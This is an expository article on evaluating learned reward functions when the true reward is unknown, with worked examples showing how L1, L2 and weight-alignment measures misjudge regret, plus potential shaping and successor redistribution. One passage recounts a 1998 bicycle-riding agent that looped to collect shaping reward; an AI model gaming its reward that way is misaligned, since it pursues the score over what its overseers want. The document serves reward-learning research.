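# Evaluating learned reward functions when the true reward is unknown, and why L1 and L2 error can mislead

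## Learned rewards, trained policies and the missing true reward

Reward learning methods use machine learning to infer a reward function from what people do or say they prefer. A reward function assigns a number to each step a system might take, and reinforcement learning trains the system to make the total of those numbers as large as possible. For a video game the function already exists, because the game keeps score. For most other tasks nobody knows how to write it down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where a simple formula over the robot's sensor readings will often reward behaviour that leaves the person dissatisfied. Learning the function from people avoids the need to write such a formula, but it is hard to judge whether the learned function is any good, because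 the true reward function, which expresses what people want, is usually not available for comparison.

### A parcel, a path and a flower bed

Suppose a delivery robot has to bring a parcel from a depot to a front door. A *state* is a situation the robot can be in, which here means at the depot, on the garden path or at the door. An *action* is a choice the robot has in a state. At the depot, it can drive straight across a flower bed to the door or turn onto the path, which leads to the door in one more step. A *transition* is a single step, written (s, a, s′), consisting of a state, an action and the state that follows. Each action in this example has one certain result, but in general an action can lead to different states with different probabilities, for instance because a wheel may slip.

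The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives each transition a number. Suppose the owner values a delivered parcel at 10 and ruined flowers at −6. Crossing the flower bed then earns 4, the step from depot to path earns 0, and the step from path to door earns 10. Nothing happens after the door.

A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions from the start. Its *return* is the discounted sum of its rewards, Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), where the *discount* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the trajectory across the flower bed has a return of 4 and the trajectory along the path has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and its expected return is the average return of the trajectories it produces, weighted by their probability. A robot that takes the path four times out of five has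 an expected return of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8. *Regret* is the expected return lost by following one policy instead of a better one, usually the best. This robot's regret is 1, and a robot that always crosses the flowers has a regret of 5. Apart from notation, these are the standard definitions, as in Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, and Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), *STARC*.

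The function with the −6 in it is the *true reward*. Suppose a reward learning method produces a *learned reward*, R̂, that is correct about the path but leaves out the −6 for the flowers. Under R̂ the crossing has a return of 10 and the path still has 9. A reinforcement learning algorithm that optimizes R̂ perfectly will therefore send the robot over the flowers every time, at a regret of 5. This regret comes from one wrong number out of three in the learned reward, not from a fault in training the policy.

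A language model that answers a prompt is the one-step case of the same scheme. The state is the prompt, the action is the whole answer, and then the episode ends, so there is nothing to discount and the return is the score of the answer. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls this a degenerate decision process with a horizon of one. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, uses the older term "bandit environment". A learned reward that scores a language model's outputs is called a *reward model*. A language model that calls tools, reads the results and acts again is in the many-step case, and usually sees only part of the state.

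### Learning a reward from demonstrations

The older way of learning a reward is inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pose as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recalls their two motives: the function might model how people and animals learn, and it might be used to build an agent that acts well in some domain. An agent can also copy the behaviour without learning a reward, but Ng and Russell thought a reward function often describes behaviour much more compactly.

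The difficulty, which they call degeneracy, is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so fits any demonstration. The garden example is a milder case. An observer who sees the owner always carry parcels round by the path, and who already knows that a delivery is worth 10, can conclude that the penalty for damaging the flowers is more than 1, because otherwise the path would not be the better route. The observer cannot tell whether the penalty is 2 or 2,000, because the demonstrations would be the same in both cases.

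So every method needs a rule for choosing among the candidate rewards. Ng and Russell suggest the reward that best separates the observed policy from other policies. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a probability model instead. They treat the reward of a trajectory as a weighted sum of its features and assume that people choose a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. They then pick the weights that make the recorded trajectories most likely. Their data came from tracking the cabs of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers for twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles. The features included road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn, and the learned weights estimate how much the drivers mind each one.

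### Learning a reward from choices

Some behaviour is hard to demonstrate and easy to recognise. Christiano and colleagues therefore showed people pairs of clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. To turn such answers into a reward they used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. Write R̂(A) for the learned reward summed over clip A. The model says that a person prefers A to B with probability

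P(A ≻ B) = exp R̂(A) / (exp R̂(A) + exp R̂(B)).

Equal sums give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, with the rating gap in place of the reward gap. The training procedure then minimises the cross-entropy loss,

loss(R̂) = − Σ log P(preferred ≻ rejected),

where the sum runs over all the labelled pairs. If the person picked the clip that leads by 1, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss; if the person picked the other one, it adds 1.31. A verdict of "equally good" counts half for each side. Christiano and colleagues also build in a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people slip now and then however large the difference.

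Ouyang and colleagues apply the same loss to answers instead of clips. Their labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs, and the reward model learns to give the higher-ranked answer in each pair a higher score. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score does not change it, and the comparisons do not determine which score should be zero. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores until the labellers' own demonstrations average zero.

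### Training loss and evaluation measure

The word "loss" has two meanings in this field that are easy to confuse. The first is a quantity to minimise in training, such as the cross-entropy above, which compares the learned reward's predictions with people's labels and doesn't involve the true reward. Similarly, if people give numerical ratings, one can train by minimising a squared error, but that error is the distance to the ratings. Computing the loss on pairs held back from training, or counting how many of those pairs the learned reward ranks the same way people did (its ranking accuracy), checks for overfitting but still compares the learned reward only with labels.

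The other job is to say how good a finished reward is. L1 and L2 error, as evaluation measures, compare two reward functions:

L1 error = average of |R̂(s, a, s′) − R(s, a, s′)|

L2 error = square root of the average of (R̂(s, a, s′) − R(s, a, s′))²

Both averages are taken over an *evaluation distribution*, which sets the weight of each transition; for a reward model, it is a distribution over prompts and answers. Some authors sum instead of averaging, which does little more than rescale the error when the set of transitions is fixed and equally weighted. In the garden, with equal weight on the three transitions, the learned reward that leaves out the flowers has an L1 error of 6/3 = 2 and an L2 error of √(36/3), about 3.5. If the evaluation distribution instead comes from 100 recorded transitions, only one of which crosses the flower bed, the L1 error drops to 0.06 and the L2 error to 0.6,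 even though the learned reward and the regret of 5 are unchanged.

L1 and L2 error are also demanding measures, because they count every wrong value as error. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) describe a range of measures for an observer who infers a reward by watching someone who is still learning what is good. The weakest tests only whether the action that looks best under the inferred reward also does well under the true one. A stronger one compares whole policies that favour better actions without always taking the best. The strongest are norms such as L2, which compare the two reward functions value by value.

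Whether the problem can be solved depends on the error measure. If we assume only that the learner's average regret goes to zero, then in a problem without states the observer can do well on the weakest measure by guessing, at each step, that the learner's last action was the best one. But for any guessing method, there is a learner for which the total L2 error grows linearly with time. Intuitively, a learner that has settled on the best option gives no more evidence of how much worse the others are. The largest single error can be bounded if the learner chooses each option with a probability that rises exponentially with its estimated reward, and the estimates converge to the truth, because the choice frequencies then carry information about the sizes of the rewards. Even then, the inferred and true rewards must first share a common zero point.

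### With the true reward and without it

In a simulated benchmark, the evaluator knows the true reward and hides it from the learner. Christiano and colleagues did this with Atari games and eight simulated robotics tasks. The learner saw only comparisons between clips, some made by paid contractors and others by a synthetic oracle, a program that always prefers the clip with more hidden reward. The researchers then used the hidden reward to score the policies. In *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, Knox and colleagues (2022) also hide the true reward during learning. They use it to generate preferences when no human provides them, and later to evaluate the policies that are optimal under the learned reward.

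L1 and L2 error are easy to compute in this situation because the evaluator can query both the learned and the true reward on any transition, but researchers often use other measures. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), for instance, compares how the two rewards rank a set of trajectories. Its tasks are long and continuous, so training any policy is computationally demanding and finding an optimal one is intractable. When even a benchmark has no true reward, Gleave and colleagues suggest training a proxy on a large set of human data and using it to evaluate methods trained on less or different data.

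Outside benchmarks, the true reward is usually unavailable, so an evaluator cannot compute the learned reward's L1 error. Michaud and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, observe that reward learning is useful precisely where nobody can specify the true reward by hand, so the comparison is impossible in the cases that most need it. For example, when Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, they had no true reward function to measure against. They could only publish videos and ask a person to watch the robot.

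Other researchers evaluate what they can observe. Nobody knows the true cost of a left turn to a Pittsburgh taxi driver, so Ziebart and colleagues tested their learned costs on 7,403 trips held out of training. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that predicts the fastest route. This is decent evidence about the drivers' routes but only indirect evidence about the costs. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to compare outputs, and the labellers preferred those of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time. This comparison tests the finished policy, and the labellers are not the users who wrote the prompts.

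*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) surveys the method that trains language models on human judgements. It notes that a reward model can be evaluated in several ways when the true reward is available, but that in most cases people use reward modelling only because the true reward is unavailable, "making direct evaluation impossible". Instead, they train a policy on the reward model and evaluate the policy's outputs. This is expensive and noisy, and the results depend on many incidental choices in the training. It also relies on human approval for both training and evaluation, so failures in the two are correlated.

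Casper and colleagues classify all these problems as "tractable", meaning that better methodology could address them without giving up the approach. The label fits the cost and the noise, but it fits the missing true reward less well, because no improvement in policy training will supply the true reward needed to calculate the error. Their formal framework starts from a person whose desires are consistent with some reward function. Yet they doubt that a reward function can represent one individual's values, let alone a whole society's, and they cite agreement rates of only 63% to 77% among annotators and researchers. If they are right, the true reward may not exist as a single function outside a benchmark, and "reward error" is measured against an idealisation.

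Two questions remain. When the true reward is available, do learned rewards with small L1 or L2 error produce policies with low regret, and do those with large error produce bad policies? When the true reward is unavailable, what can an evaluator use instead of comparing the learned reward with it, and what must the evaluator assume to trust that substitute?

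## What L1 and L2 error measure, and how they misjudge a reward

Changing the units of a learned reward changes its L1 and L2 error but not the best behaviour. Suppose a method recovers the garden owner's values perfectly but expresses them in cents. Crossing the flower bed then earns 400, turning onto the path earns 0 and stepping from the path to the door earns 1,000, instead of the true 4, 0 and 10. The L1 error is (396 + 0 + 990)/3 = 462. The robot still takes the path, because the path's return of 900 is higher than the flower bed's 400, just as 9 is higher than 4, so the regret is zero. The learned reward that left out the flowers had an L1 error of only 2 but a regret of 5.

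Skalse and colleagues show more generally that multiplying a reward function R by a positive number c leaves the policy ordering unchanged, yet the L2 distance between R and cR grows without limit as c grows. Conversely, for any positive ε, εR and −εR order the policies in opposite ways (unless R is constant), yet the distance between them approaches zero as ε does. With ε = 0.001, the true rewards in the garden are 0.004, 0 and 0.010, and the learned rewards are their negatives. The L1 error is only 0.009, but the robot drives over the flowers because −0.004 is better than −0.009.

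The robot's regret is only 0.005 in the same small units. A reward function has no natural unit, so we can't tell from this number alone whether the loss matters. Skalse and colleagues therefore divide regret by the difference in return between the best and worst policies. In the garden that difference is also 0.005, so the robot has done as badly as it could.

Dividing reward functions by their own size before comparing them removes differences in scale. Skalse and colleagues tested this, among many other measures, on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. For each pair, they calculated the regret from optimising one reward and scoring the resulting policy by the other, in both directions. Plain L1 and L2 distance had similar correlations with this regret, 0.296 and 0.304. Dividing each reward by its L1 or L2 norm first roughly doubled the correlations,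 to 0.597 and 0.618.

These figures partly reflect how the researchers built their rewards. They multiplied a random reward by a factor of up to 10 with 70% probability, added a constant with 30% probability, and half the time added potential shaping, a term that leaves the policy ordering unchanged. Plain L1 and L2 distance would probably do better on learned rewards that already had the same scale as the true reward.

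### Four answers to one prompt

Even on a shared scale, the learned reward with the lowest L1 or L2 error can be the wrong one to choose. Suppose a prompt has four possible answers and only the first is right, so the true rewards are (1, 0, 0, 0). The policy gives whichever answer has the highest learned reward. The table lists four estimates a learner might produce, with errors summed over the answers.

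| Learned reward | L1 error | L2 error | Answer given | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 1.2) | 1.2 | 1.2 | wrong | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | 1.6 | 0.8 | right | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0, −1.2) | 1.2 | 1.2 | right | 0 |
| (0.45, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55) | 2.2 | 1.1 | wrong | 1 |

Between (1, 0, 0, 1.2) and (0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), an evaluator using L2 error would choose the second, which leads to the right answer, and one using L1 error would choose the first, which leads to a wrong one. But L1 error can also be the better guide. Between (1, 0, 0, −1.2) and (0.45, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55), the first has the lower L1 error and no regret, while the second has the lower L2 error and a regret of 1.

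Both norms ignore the sign of each error. Scoring a wrong answer 1.2 too high makes the policy choose it, and scoring it 1.2 too low only makes the policy avoid it more firmly, but the two mistakes add the same amount to either norm. The norms also ignore whether an error changes which answer scores highest. L2 squares each error, so one big mistake raises it more than several small ones with the same sum, and it therefore favours estimates that spread their error thinly. Thinly spread error can be harmless or harmful, depending on the signs. If the true reward is (1, 0, 0, 0), the estimates (1.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) are both off by 0.4 on every answer, so they have the same L1 and L2 errors. But the first keeps the right answer a full point ahead, while the second shrinks its lead to 0.2.

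A small enough error does guarantee that the policy gives the right answer. A wrong answer can overtake the right one only if the errors on those two answers add up to at least the true gap between them, which here is 1. So a summed L1 error below 1 is enough for the guarantee, and by the same reasoning so is an L2 error below 1/√2, about 0.71. These limits are tight. The estimate (0.49, 0.51, 0, 0) is just over both, with an L1 error of 1.02 and an L2 error of 0.72, and it has a regret of 1. Every estimate in the table exceeds these limits, so its L1 and L2 errors alone don't determine whether the policy gives the right answer. If the evaluator averages the errors instead of summing them, the limit shrinks as the number of answers grows. With a thousand answers, the average L1 error would have to stay below 0.001.

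The regrets in the table are for a policy that always gives the top-scoring answer. Some training methods deliberately keep the policy random, for example by choosing each answer with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Such a policy gives the right answer 29% of the time under (0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) and 34% of the time under (1, 0, 0, 1.2), so the reward with zero regret in the table is now the worse of the two. The scale of the reward also matters for this kind of policy. Multiplying (0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) by ten leaves the ordering of policies unchanged, but the training rule picks a different policy, which raises the share of right answers from 29% to 71%.

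### Training on the mean or the median

The choice between absolute and squared error also comes up in training, when people rate actions numerically and the learner fits those ratings. If the ratings of an action vary, predicting their mean minimizes expected squared error, while predicting their median minimizes expected absolute error. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) explains this result for forecasting in general.

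The choice between squared and absolute loss matters little when noise is symmetric, because the mean and median are the same, but it matters a lot when payoffs are lopsided. Suppose action A yields 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, while action B always yields 1. With unlimited data, a learner trained with squared loss gives A its mean payoff of 4 and B a reward of 1, so the policy picks A. A learner trained with absolute loss gives A its median payoff of 0 and B a reward of 1, so the policy picks B and earns 3 less per choice on average. Under absolute loss, any action that succeeds less than half the time and yields nothing when it fails gets a reward of 0, no matter how large the payoff from a success.

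The mean is the right target because expected return is linear in the rewards. Averaging the possible rewards and then computing a policy's return gives the same number as computing its return under each possible reward and then averaging. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) adapts a result by Ramachandran and Amir (2007) to show that a policy that is optimal for the expected reward function also maximises expected return. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states this in terms of regret: the policy that is optimal for the mean reward has the lowest expected regret of all policies. A policy that is optimal for the median reward has no similar guarantee.

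Absolute error can mislead in evaluation for the same reason. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset whose value is usually low and occasionally very high. The "statistician" knew the process that generated the data and always predicted the true mean, while the "pessimist" predicted 0.05 every day. The pessimist had a slightly lower mean absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), but the statistician had a much lower mean squared error (5.07 against 7.61). The pessimist knew nothing about the asset, but the median of such a skewed distribution is less than half its mean, and a low constant guess happens to be closer to the median than the mean is. An evaluator who scores a reward model by its mean absolute error on skewed ratings could be fooled by a model that gives everything a low score.

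The argument for squared loss depends on the extreme ratings being genuine. Suppose ten people rate B, and nine enter 1 while the tenth enters 100 by mistake. The mean is 10.9, but the median is still 1. Squared loss then makes B look better than A, so the policy picks B and loses 3 units of reward per choice, the same as with absolute loss. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) describes a common compromise, the Huber loss, which penalises small errors quadratically and large ones linearly, so the best prediction lies between the median and the mean. If the penalty becomes linear at an error of 1, the learner gives A a reward of 0.67 and B a reward of 1.11, and the policy still picks B. If it becomes linear at 3, the rewards are 2 and 1.33, and the policy picks A.

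The compromise can work, but choosing a good changeover point requires knowing how large a genuine payoff can be. The ratings don't contain that information, because a rare real 10 and a mistyped 10 look the same in the data.

Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object to the mean on other grounds. Their example is a chain of five states with true rewards of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the left end. The expert always tries to move right, which is optimal. A Bayesian learner starts from a prior centred on the true rewards and updates it after seeing this behaviour. The best action at the left end under the mean of the resulting distribution over reward functions is to stay there, which contradicts the demonstrations, whereas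 the expert's policy is optimal under the single most probable reward function.

This example is consistent with the result about expected regret, which concerns the average over all the reward functions the learner considers possible, while Choi and Kim check one true reward. Their learner also allows for an expert who makes mistakes, so it gives some probability to reward functions under which the demonstrated actions are bad, and these shift the mean. The example is better read as a warning that the quality of the mean depends on the quality of the distribution it is taken from.

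### Weight error and robot routes

The cases so far are small, and some are contrived. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) ask whether the same thing happens in robot planning, where researchers routinely evaluate learned rewards by comparing parameters. As in the taxi study, the learner usually has to find the weights of a trajectory's features, such as its length and how close it comes to people. Two common measures are the mean squared error of the weights and *alignment*, the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weight vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Researchers can instead let the robot plan with the learned weights and compute how much reward the user would assign to the resulting trajectory, either as regret or as a share of the best available reward. Wilde and Alonso-Mora call this share the relative reward.

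Comparing weights is useful because a robot with the user's exact weights can plan well in any kitchen with the same features. The reward a robot obtains in one kitchen is weak evidence of how well it will do in the next. But comparing weights ignores the planner, which turns them into a route.

Their first example is a vehicle that drives at constant speed along Dubins paths, which are made of straight lines and circular arcs. The features are the path's length and jerkiness, both counted negatively. The user weights them equally, at (0.5, 0.5), and the two estimates of these weights are (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4). Both estimates have a mean squared error of 0.01 and an alignment of 0.98, so they are equally good by either measure. On the first route, the user loses 0.08 in reward (the regret) when the vehicle plans with (0.4, 0.6), and 0.52 when it plans with (0.6, 0.4). With a different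 destination, the regret is 0.17 for (0.4, 0.6) and zero for (0.6, 0.4). The published table seems to contain two misprints. It lists a squared error of 0.01 for the user's own weights, which should be 0, and a relative reward of 0.1 for (0.6, 0.4) on the second route, which should be 1 because the regret is zero.

The example shows both failures that Wilde and Alonso-Mora later prove in general. Their first theorem is that there is no limit on how much reward the robot can lose if the alignment is below 1, however close it is. The same holds for the squared error of the weights. For instance, let the user's weights be (0.5, 0.5) and the learned weights (0.51, 0.49), which gives an alignment of 0.9998. The robot can stay put, with features (0, 0), or take a trajectory with features (10,000, −10,200). The user's score for that trajectory is −100, but the learned score is 5,100 − 4,998 = 102,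 so the robot takes it and loses 100. Larger features can make the loss arbitrarily large.

The calculation also shows that the regret can never exceed the L2 distance between the two weight vectors multiplied by the L2 distance between the features of the two trajectories. If the features have a known range, a small enough weight error therefore limits the regret, as a small enough reward error did in the case of the four answers. Real routes have limited length and jerkiness, so the theorem's "unbounded" regret describes the worst case over all conceivable planning problems, not any one robot. Wilde and Alonso-Mora acknowledge that they do not determine which features would allow a tighter bound.

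Their second theorem shows that even if the learned weights obtain nearly all the available reward in the training problem, the relative reward in some test problems can be anywhere down to zero. For instance, a robot that learns to carry dishes through an empty kitchen may do so perfectly with a badly wrong weight on keeping away from people, because there is no one in the kitchen to avoid.

Both theorems stem from the irregular way routes respond to weights. For a fixed route, the reward is linear in the user's weights. But as the learned weights change, the planner often returns the same route over a range of values and then switches abruptly to another. Wilde and Alonso-Mora describe a robot that has to get round an obstacle. Over a range of weights it takes the tightest feasible detour on one side, and it changes to the other side only when the weight on path length is high enough. A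 weight error within that range therefore does no harm, even if it is large, but a slight error that crosses the boundary can produce a much worse route.

To see how often this matters, Wilde and Alonso-Mora ran simulations on three tasks:

- a vehicle on Dubins paths, with three features: length, jerk and closeness to people;
- a driving simulator that other researchers had used before, with four features: speed, lane keeping, orientation on the road and closeness to another car;
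- a robot arm that serves drinks, with eight features describing the choice of drink and how the arm moves over a plate and a stove.

For each task they drew 100 random weight vectors, took some of them as users, and treated all 100 as possible estimates of each user's weights. Repeating this with 40 random seeds gave 1,000 combinations of a user and a planning problem. In each combination they computed the correlation between alignment and relative reward. The first three rows of the table give these results, and the last three show how well relative reward in a training problem predicted relative reward in other problems of the same kind. Pearson correlation measures how close a relationship is to a straight line, while Spearman correlation compares only the rankings.

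| Comparison | Task | Mean Pearson | Range of Pearson | Mean Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and reward | Dubins | 0.41 | −0.30 to 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Alignment and reward | Driver | 0.45 | −0.39 to 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Alignment and reward | Drinks | 0.45 | −0.06 to 0.87 | 0.42 |
| Training and test reward | Dubins | 0.44 | −0.50 to 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Training and test reward | Driver | 0.48 | −0.57 to 0.90 | 0.76 |
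| Training and test reward | Drinks | 0.80 | −0.21 to 1.00 | 0.80 |

The averages for alignment are modest, but the ranges are more worrying. For some users alignment tracked the reward almost perfectly, while for others better alignment went with a slightly worse route. The individual plots show that in some problems almost any estimate with an alignment above 0.5 produced a near-optimal route. In others, estimates with an alignment of about 0.95 obtained less than a quarter of the reward, on a scale normalised within each plot. An evaluator who sees only the alignment cannot tell which kind of problem this is. Rescaling the weights would not help, because a cosine already ignores the length of the vectors.

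The training-to-test results are more mixed than the second theorem might suggest. Wilde and Alonso-Mora call the correlations for the Dubins and driving tasks weak. That is fair for the Dubins task, but the average rank correlation in the driving task was 0.76, so the estimates that did best in training usually did well on the test problems too. For the drinks robot, both correlations averaged 0.80 but fell below zero in the worst cases. Wilde and Alonso-Mora recommend evaluating on several test problems. They suggest that choosing these adversarially might bound the error in any problem, which random test problems cannot do.

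One limit of the study is that its estimates were random vectors spread over the whole range of possible weights, rather than learned ones. Learned estimates are likely to be closer to the truth and to err in particular directions, so the correlation among them may be lower or higher than the one measured over random vectors. The experiments also tested only alignment, so the evidence against the squared weight error consists of the first theorem and the Dubins example. The planning problems were relatively simple, and Wilde and Alonso-Mora leave open how severe the effects are in more realistic ones.

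### Learned weights on a grid

The older experiments by Choi and Kim help with the first of these limits because they report both the L2 error and the loss in value for learned rewards. An agent moves on a grid divided into regions, each with its own reward. In the largest version, with 32 × 32 cells and 1,024 regions, every cell is a region, so the L2 error of the weights is the L2 error of the reward function. Each learning algorithm received ten 50-step trajectories from an expert. Choi and Kim then computed how much value the agent loses, under the true reward, by following the optimal policy for the learned one.

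Maximum margin planning, an algorithm that looks for a reward under which the expert's policy clearly beats the alternatives, had an L2 error of 3.17, and its policy lost 8.87 in value. One of Choi and Kim's own algorithms, which looks for the single most probable reward, had the same L2 error but lost only 0.87. The maximum entropy method, which Ziebart and colleagues had used on the taxi data, had an L2 error of 25.52 and lost 2.91. Ranking the algorithms by L2 error would put maximum entropy far behind maximum margin planning, although the maximum entropy policy lost only a third as much value. The same reversal occurs on the smaller grids. With 24 × 24 cells and 36 regions, maximum margin planning had an error of 0.85 and lost 10.74, while maximum entropy had an error of 6.05 and lost 0.33.

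Choi and Kim attribute the poor policies of maximum margin planning to the small amount of training data. Its L2 error was probably low because the true weights were small and it favoured small weights, as did the other algorithms with the lowest errors. A learned reward of zero everywhere would have an L2 error of about 3.2 if the true weights had a standard deviation of 0.1. (The paper gives 0.1 as their variance, but the reported errors fit a standard deviation of 0.1 much better.) If so, the shared error of 3.17 reflects little more than how close both algorithms' weights were to zero, and the tenfold difference in lost value comes from the pattern of those small weights, which barely affects the L2 error.

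## Different rewards that call for the same behaviour

Rewards can differ in several ways without changing the policy ordering. They can be in different units, which multiplies every return by the same positive number. Reward can also move from one step of a trajectory to another, or from one possible result of an action to another.

### Moving reward between steps

Suppose a robot at a junction can go left or right, and either way the episode ends one step later. Going left gives a reward of 1 and then 0, and going right gives 0 at both steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the returns are 1 for left and 0 for right, so the robot should go left. Now suppose a learned reward function gives −8 and then +10 on the left, and the correct zeros on the right. Its errors on the left are 9 and 10, so its average L1 error over the four transitions is 4.75. But the return for going left is still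 −8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1, so the robot still goes left. A learned reward function whose only mistake is to give 1.1 for the first step to the right has an average L1 error of just 0.275, but it makes the robot go right.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described this kind of change, *potential shaping*. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), the potential, and changes the reward to

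R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the example, Φ is −10 at the left state and 0 elsewhere. The reward for stepping into the left state changes by 0.9 × (−10) = −9, from 1 to −8, and the reward for stepping out of it changes by +10, from 0 to 10. The second change comes one step later, so the discount reduces it to 9 and the two cancel. The same cancellation happens at every state along a trajectory except the first and last. After n steps, shaping has changed the return by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the trajectory goes on forever, the first term shrinks to zero and leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected return by the same amount.

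If episodes end, the final state must have a potential of zero. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) includes this condition in its definition. Suppose someone breaks this rule by shaping the garden reward with a potential of 100 at the front door and 0 elsewhere. The route over the flower bed then has a return of 4 + 90 = 94, and the path has a return of 0.9 × (10 + 90) = 90. The robot drives over the flowers because that route earns the arrival bonus one step sooner.

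Adding a constant c to every reward is harmless for a robot that acts forever, because it is equivalent to shaping with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state. When some trajectories are longer than others, it can change which behaviour is best. Subtracting 10 from every step in the garden gives the flower bed a return of −6 and the path a return of −10, because the path takes two steps, and this makes the flower bed the better choice. A language model that gives a single answer always takes one step, so adding a constant is harmless even if it differs between prompts. For example, a reward model that scores every answer to one prompt 100 too high and every answer to another 50 too low still ranks the answers to each prompt correctly.

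Ng and colleagues studied extra rewards that guide a learner during training. Such rewards can encourage the wrong behaviour. Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that an agent learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal instead rode in a loop, collecting the extra reward repeatedly. Potential shaping avoids this because the extra reward an agent gains on entering a state is taken away when it leaves. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, apart from rescaling, any other change to the reward may lead to suboptimal policies unless one makes further assumptions about the environment.

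Two rewards that differ only by shaping have the same best policy, but a learner may find it sooner with one than with the other. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, shaping has the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates of how good each action is.

### Moving reward between outcomes

Now suppose the last stretch of the garden path is rough, and one parcel in five falls into a puddle there. The owner values a dry parcel at 10 and a wet one at 5, so driving down the path gives an average reward of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. A learned reward that gives 0 for a dry parcel and 45 for a wet one misrepresents what the owner wants, but it also averages 9, and the robot cannot choose whether the parcel falls. Under both rewards, the path has an expected return of 8.1 and the flower bed a return of 4.

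This is *successor redistribution*. Two rewards differ in this way if, for every state s and action a,

E[R₂(s, a, s′)] = E[R₁(s, a, s′)],

where the average is over the states s′ that can follow. Expected return depends only on these averages, so redistribution leaves the expected return of every policy exactly as it was. It also allows any reward at all on transitions that never happen.

These changes allow many kinds of harmless error. In an environment with 32 states and 4 actions, like the random ones that Skalse and colleagues used to test distances, a reward function consists of 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 numbers. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) gives a formula showing that shaping and redistribution can together change it in 4,000 independent directions. Only the remaining 96 can affect the order of the policies. If a learner's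 errors were independent and of the same typical size everywhere, about 98% of its expected squared error would be harmless. Real errors are unlikely to be that even, and a learner that uses a simpler form of reward can make fewer kinds of harmless error.

### The same best policy but a different ordering

Two rewards can have the same best policy but rank all the others differently. This cannot happen in the original garden, which has two routes, because a policy there is determined by one number, the probability of taking the path. Any reward that makes the path better ranks all policies by that number, so a learned flower penalty of 2 gives the same ranking as one of 2,000.

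A third route is enough to change this. Suppose the robot can also cross the lawn, for a return of 6. The true returns are 9 for the path, 6 for the lawn and 4 for the flower bed. If the learner puts the penalty for the flowers at 2 instead of 6, the flower bed has a learned return of 8. The path is still best, but the flower bed now ranks above the lawn. If the robot takes the path only 80% of the time, using the lawn for the rest gives an average true return of 8.4, while using the flower bed, which has the higher learned return, gives 8. And if the owner closes the path, the robot will always drive over the flowers. Gleave and colleagues give a similar example with three states, in which an agent that has learned A > C > B instead of A > B > C behaves perfectly until A is out of reach, and then goes to C, the worst state.

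Two rewards R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal policies exactly when each state can be assigned a value ψ(s) such that E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] equals ψ(s) for the actions that are best under R₁ and is lower for all others (Skalse). How much lower doesn't matter, so in the garden the learned returns of the lawn and the flower bed can be anything below 9.

Two rewards must meet a much stricter condition to rank all policies in the same order. Ranking the three routes correctly is not enough, because a policy can choose between routes at random. Suppose the true returns for the path, the lawn and the flower bed are 9, 6 and 4, and the learned returns are 9, 8 and 4. A robot that tosses a coin between the path and the flower bed has an expected return of 6.5 under both rewards. That is better than the lawn under the true reward but worse under the learned one.

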